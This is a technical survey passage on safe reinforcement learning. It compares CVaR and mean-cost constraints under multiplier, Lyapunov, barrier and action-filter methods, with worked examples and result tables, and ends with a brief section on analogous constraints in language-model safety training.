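*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to testing both kinds of method together. It compares its own algorithm, Safe SAC, with a Lyapunov method under a limit on mean cost and with WCSAC under a CVaR limit, but in separate experiments. Safe SAC adds the accumulated cost to the state and reduces the reward once an episode exceeds the limit. It also rejects an action if the cost so far plus the predicted future cost is too high.

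The Lyapunov test used an 8 by 8 grid with 18 pits, each with a random cost between 1 and 1.5, and a cost limit of 2. The Lyapunov agent earned the most reward of the constrained methods, but its cost was more than twice the limit. The method of Satija and colleagues also exceeded the limit. Safe SAC settled within it after about 1,000 episodes. In contrast, the Lyapunov agents tested by Chow and colleagues on a larger grid stayed within the limit once they had found a safe policy.

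Safe SAC performed about as well as WCSAC on StaticEnv and slightly better in a simulation of cars merging on a motorway. These results don't show that WCSAC beats the Lyapunov method, even though Safe SAC did. WCSAC works only with continuous actions, so it can't be run on the grid, which has four discrete moves. In the StaticEnv test, Jiang and colleagues also set WCSAC to α = 0.9, which makes its limit almost a limit on the mean.

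Their theory also uses a different CVaR limit. In it, the average excess over the cost limit d is at most some number β, with episodes under the limit counted as zero. By the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula with a threshold of d, CVaR is then at most d + β/α. With d = 25 and β = 0.5, CVaR at α = 0.1 could be as high as 30. The penalty the researcher chooses determines β, so a user cannot set a CVaR limit directly.

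Researchers have tested CPO against all three families, but its performance varies too much between studies to let us compare the families indirectly. The table shows return and mean cost on the level 1 Goal task with Point, with a cost limit of 25.

| Study | CPO | PPO or TRPO with a multiplier | WCSAC, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WCSAC follow-up study | 21.5 / 43.0 | 17.8 / 24.5 | 19.5 / 37.2 (Gaussian), 9.2 / 20.8 (quantile) |
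| Eckel and colleagues | −0.4 / 42.6 | −1.6 / 27.1 | −5.1 / 42.0 |
| OmniSafe | 20.5 / 28.8 | 13.0 / 25.8 (PPO), 18.5 / 23.0 (TRPO) | Not tested |
| Belouadah and colleagues | 22.6 / 26.9 | 21.8 / 22.0 | Not tested |

CPO's return was above 20 in three of the studies and zero in the one by Eckel and colleagues. Training length cannot explain the difference, since the last three studies all used 10 million steps. The first study used the older Safety Gym suite, but its CPO results are closer to those of the last two studies than to those of Eckel and colleagues. Even Belouadah and colleagues, who used OmniSafe's own code, got a much higher return for PPO with a multiplier than OmniSafe's published figure.

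Eckel and colleagues also got far worse results from WCSAC than its designers did, so their Goal result is weak evidence against CVaR methods in general. An informative test would first reproduce the published results for each method, then train all of them with the same limit and report both the mean and CVaR over many more than ten episodes.

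## Can a Lyapunov or barrier method enforce a CVaR limit?

A logarithmic barrier can enforce a CVaR limit if it uses an estimate of CVaR in place of the mean cost. Zhang and Weng (2021) built such a method in *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning*. The Lyapunov construction also works for CVaR once the state includes the accumulated cost, although no published algorithm appears to use it this way.

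Methods can therefore differ in what they limit and in how they enforce the limit, and SAC-LB and WCSAC differ in both. SAC-LB puts a barrier on mean cost, while WCSAC puts a multiplier on CVaR. Eckel and colleagues also ran SAC with a multiplier on mean cost, which helps to separate the two effects. On their Goal task, replacing the multiplier with a barrier hardly changed the return, while replacing both the mean with CVaR and the ordinary critic with a distributional one made it far worse. They did not test a barrier on CVaR. Kim and Oh's comparison isolates the effect of the limit more cleanly, because they changed only the limit by running one method at α = 1 and α = 0.125.

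### Which combinations exist

Zhang and Weng's algorithm is called SDPO. Two other methods combine CVaR with control barrier functions. *Tail-Safe Hedging* (Zhang, 2025) trains a trading agent on CVaR and uses barrier functions to filter its trades. *DiffCVaR* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) puts CVaR inside the filter.

| What the limit covers | Multiplier | Lyapunov constraint | Logarithmic barrier | Action filter |
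|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean episode cost | PPO or SAC with a multiplier, CSPO | Safe DQN, SDDPG, LBPO | IPO, SAC-LB, LBPO | SDDPG-a, SOOPER |
| CVaR of episode cost | WCSAC, ORAC, SL-SAC | None found | SDPO | None found (DiffCVaR limits the CVaR of single steps) |
| Every state | Mean limit set to zero | Stability certificates | None found | RL-CBF, PS2-RL, Tail-Safe |

LBPO appears twice because it puts a barrier on the Lyapunov rule. CPO and its CVaR version, TRC, are missing because they enforce the limit by restricting each policy update. Tail-Safe is in the bottom row because CVaR is its training objective, and its only hard limits apply to every state.

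### From a CVaR limit to a Lyapunov function

The Lyapunov construction needs a cost that adds up over an episode and a limit on its mean. CVaR doesn't have this form, but the excess over a fixed threshold does. Ignore discounting, and let C be the total cost of an episode:

1. Fix a threshold ν no higher than d. By the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, a policy meets the CVaR limit if ν + E[max(0, C − ν)] / α ≤ d.
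2. Rearranging gives E[max(0, C − ν)] ≤ α(d − ν), which is a limit on a mean.
3. Add z, the part of the threshold not yet used, to the state. After the last step of the task, add one settlement step with a cost of max(0, −z), and make every other step free. The total is then exactly the excess.
4. Take a baseline policy whose expected excess is at most α(d − ν), and build L(s, z) from its expected future excess plus a share of the slack. Before settlement, a policy is permitted if E[L(s′, z − c)] ≤ L(s, z) in every state.
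5. Unrolling this inequality gives E[max(0, C − ν)] ≤ L(s₀, ν) ≤ α(d − ν), so CVaR is at most d.

Chow and colleagues require L to be zero once the episode has ended, so the settlement step counts the excess before then. The rest of their safety proof applies unchanged. Two recent results support the middle steps. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) obtains ordinary dynamic programming equations by tracking the accumulated cost in the state. According to *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026), the expected excess (in that paper, a shortfall in reward) is linear in the action probabilities when the threshold is fixed. The best permitted choice in each state is therefore still the solution to a small linear program.

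The two-step problem illustrates the rule. Each move has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and CVaR at α = 0.5 must be at most 1.95. With ν = 1, only an episode with two moves has an excess, which is 1, and the expected excess can be at most 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475. A baseline that always moves at the first step and moves again with probability 0.2 has an expected excess of 0.2, which leaves a slack of 0.275. If all the slack goes to the state after a first move, the budget there is 0.475, and the agent may move again with probability 0.475. This is the best policy under the CVaR limit, with an expected reward of 1.475. An agent that stayed at the first step still has z = 1, so the rule lets it move freely at the second. A budget that ignored accumulated cost could not distinguish this agent from one that had already moved.

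A different threshold gives a different problem:

| Threshold ν | Limit on the expected excess | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| 0.5 | 0.725 | 1.225 |
| 1 | 0.475 | 1.475 |
| 1.5 | 0.225 | 1.45 |
| 1.95 | 0 | 1 |

Every policy in the table meets the CVaR limit, so a poor threshold lowers reward but doesn't violate the limit. In the last row, the threshold equals the cost limit and no episode may exceed it. *Saute RL* (2022) also requires every episode to stay within the limit, so it starts its extra state variable at d.

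### What the larger problem costs

The extra variable multiplies the number of states. On the 25 by 25 grid with up to 200 steps, the accumulated cost can take 201 values, which turns 625 cells into about 126,000 states. A neural network needs only one more input, but it has to learn good estimates for combinations of position and accumulated cost that rarely occur in training.

The excess also gives the critic a sparse signal, because it arrives only at the end of the episode. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* spreads the excess over the episode by counting, at each step, only the part of the cost that takes the running total above the threshold. With ν = 10 and costs of 6, 6 and 3, the steps count 0, 2 and 3, which add up to the excess of 5. The paper uses this to maximise the CVaR of reward without a cost limit, but it also suits the Lyapunov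 construction. The new step costs are never negative and never larger than the original ones, so the settlement step is unnecessary. Without discounting, z can also stop at zero, because all later costs count in full. With ν = 5, the grid then needs only 3,750 states.

Redistribution matters even more in tasks that never end, where the original version postpones the excess forever. The paper proves that the only bounded solution of that version's Bellman equation is zero everywhere, so a Lyapunov rule built on such a critic would permit anything. However, redistribution cannot make bad episodes more common.

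Finding the threshold ν requires an outer search. One way is to improve the policy with ν fixed, reset ν to the new policy's value at risk, and repeat. The reset is safe because the value at risk minimises the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression, so resetting ν cannot reduce the slack. Lee and colleagues do something similar for their per-step CVaR limit, updating the threshold and the multiplier on fresh data after each policy update.

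Alternating between optimizing the policy for a fixed ν and setting ν to that policy's value at risk can get stuck at a suboptimal policy. Suppose α = 0.5 and d = 10, and each episode is a single choice among doing nothing (cost 0, reward 0), an option with cost 9 and reward 5, and an option with cost 100 and reward 100. With ν = 0, the best policy takes the third option one time in 20 and otherwise does nothing, for an expected reward of 5. Its value at risk is still 0, so ν never changes, even though ν = 9 would allow an expected reward of about 5.5.

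The most serious drawback is probably sensitivity to error, because an error in the expected excess becomes 1/α times as large in CVaR. If each of 200 steps violates the Lyapunov rule by 0.001, the expected excess can be 0.2 too high, and CVaR at α = 0.05 can be 4 too high. The slack shrinks in the same proportion, so a baseline whose CVaR is 5 below the limit leaves only 0.25 of expected excess to divide over the episode.

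### SDPO puts a logarithmic barrier on CVaR

SDPO extends IPO, the method that adds a logarithm of the slack to PPO's objective. In place of the mean cost, Zhang and Weng allow any differentiable measure of the cost distribution, such as its variance or CVaR:

> maximise L(π) + log(d − CVaR(π)) / t.

A quantile critic like the one in WCSAC estimates CVaR. The standard policy-gradient formula applies to averages, so Zhang and Weng connect the policy network to the critic and differentiate through both. A barrier method also needs a safe policy to start from, and they suggest staying still for a robot and holding cash for an investor.

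The SDPO paper proves the same bound on lost reward as for IPO and points out that IPO's proof assumed convexity without stating it. The new proof instead assumes that the Lagrangian objective has a single stationary point, which a neural-network policy is unlikely to satisfy. The paper also lists SDPO as safe during learning, but SDPO, like IPO, does not check whether a gradient step has crossed the limit.

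Varying starting positions weaken the limit further, because SDPO averages the CVaRs from the different starts. Zhang and Weng call this the more cautious choice, but it is more cautious only than taking the CVaR of the cost averaged over starts, which is not the cost of any actual episode. In the earlier example with two starting layouts, SDPO's average is 20, while the CVaR over all episodes is 25.

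The CVaR experiments set a lower limit on the worst rewards and used no separate cost. On random problems with 1,000 states and 10 actions, the worst tenth of total rewards had to average at least 51. SDPO and the multiplier method from *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs* (2014) both met this limit, but SDPO reached it faster over ten runs. The older method has no critic, so the barrier may not be the reason SDPO was faster.

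In a second test, SDPO traded shares using market data from 2019, with CVaR required to show no loss. It made less profit at smaller α, but at all three risk levels it eventually earned more than PPO without a limit, and PPO broke the requirement. The test covers only one year of prices, which is weak evidence for any trading rule.

On Safety Gym, Zhang and Weng limited only the mean cost. SDPO earned more reward than IPO or learned faster on every task they tried, and sometimes did both. Both methods used a barrier on the mean, so the gain more likely came from the distributional critic. How a barrier on CVaR performs on Safety Gym is still unknown.

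### Uncertainty-aware Lyapunov learning still limits the mean

The closest published method to the missing Lyapunov combination is safe DQN with a more cautious choice of actions. Jeddi, Dehghani and Shafieezadeh (2021), in *Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning*, train an ensemble of networks to predict the probability that a sequence of actions will break the constraint. The agent chooses the sequence with the lowest score:

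> weight₁ × mean prediction + weight₂ × standard deviation of the predictions.

This looks like WCSAC's Gaussian formula, but the standard deviation here measures how much the networks disagree, rather than how much cost varies between episodes. That disagreement should shrink as data accumulate, even if one episode in 20 still has a very high cost. The Lyapunov rule still limits expected cost. The paper prints the second weight as −2,000. Since the agent minimises the score, a negative weight favours uncertain actions, so either the sign is a misprint or this part of the method encourages exploration.

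The tests used grids in which each obstacle hit had a cost of 1. With fixed obstacles and limits of 1 and 5, the new agent stayed within the limit from the first episodes of training, whereas safe DQN did so only towards the end. On a 16 by 16 grid with eight moving obstacles, a partial view and a limit of 10, safe DQN became safe only late in training, and PPO and TRPO with a multiplier never became safe. Jeddi and colleagues credit much of the gain to a Transformer, a network that gives the agent a memory of earlier steps, but they did not test the memory separately from the cautious action choice. They report average cost, so the results don't show whether the worst episodes improved.

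### CVaR combined with an action filter

Tail-Safe trains an agent to hedge a portfolio of options, which means trading to offset its possible losses. It uses PPO with a quantile critic to reduce the CVaR of the agent's losses, lowering α from 0.10 to 0.025 during training. A quadratic program then makes the smallest change to each proposed trade that keeps it within limits on borrowing, short positions and accumulated losses. Tail-Safe minimizes CVaR without imposing a limit d on it, so it doesn't guarantee an acceptable value.

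In an ablation, Zhang trained for average performance and kept the filter. The hard limits still held, but the worst losses were larger than with CVaR training. The filter checks each trade separately, so it cannot control the distribution of final losses, and CVaR training alone would not rule out a forbidden trade. The published table gives only the direction of each change, and all the markets were synthetic.

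Zhang reports no violations of the hard limits when the program had a solution without relaxing a constraint. This is true almost by definition, so it is more useful to know how often no such solution existed. Zhang describes these cases as rare.

DiffCVaR uses CVaR to set how cautious the filter is. A wheeled robot crosses a crowd of moving obstacles that may suddenly turn left or right. For each nearby obstacle, the filter takes the worst fraction of possible movements and requires the barrier condition to hold on average over those movements. The policy learns the size of that fraction and an extra safety distance along with its actions.

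| Method, 20 obstacles | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| DiffCVaR | 97.0% | 2.6% |
| Same policy network, fixed fraction and distance | 84.8% | 14.4% |
| Same policy network, no filter | 80.4% | 19.6% |
| BarrierNet, a trained filter that ignores uncertainty | 83.2% | 16.2% |

Most of the improvement came from learning when to be cautious, since a CVaR filter with fixed settings was only slightly better than no filter. The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. Wang and colleagues allow a total risk of 0.5 at every step, and a typical run lasts about 69 steps. Even with their tighter formula, the proven lower bound on the probability of a collision-free run is below one in a million. A low CVaR at each step therefore gives little information about the CVaR of an episode.

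### The same choices in language models

Developers who train language models on human preferences face the same two choices. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced for reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm as a cost. According to *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), it limits expected cost because keeping every possible response under the limit is hard with neural networks. The average can therefore stay under the limit even when a few responses are very harmful. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) limits the distribution of cost instead, while *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes using the average reward of the worst fraction α of responses as a training objective rather than a limit. CBF-LLM instead uses a control barrier function to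 filter the choice of each token, a word or piece of a word. *BarrierSteer* (2026) applies the filter to the model's internal activations and uses learned safety classifiers as barriers. Earlier filters of this kind let text come arbitrarily close to the toxicity threshold, so *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) combines Lyapunov and barrier conditions to keep a fixed distance from it. As with robots, these filters protect only against what their barriers measure, so a harmful response that the classifier misses will get through.
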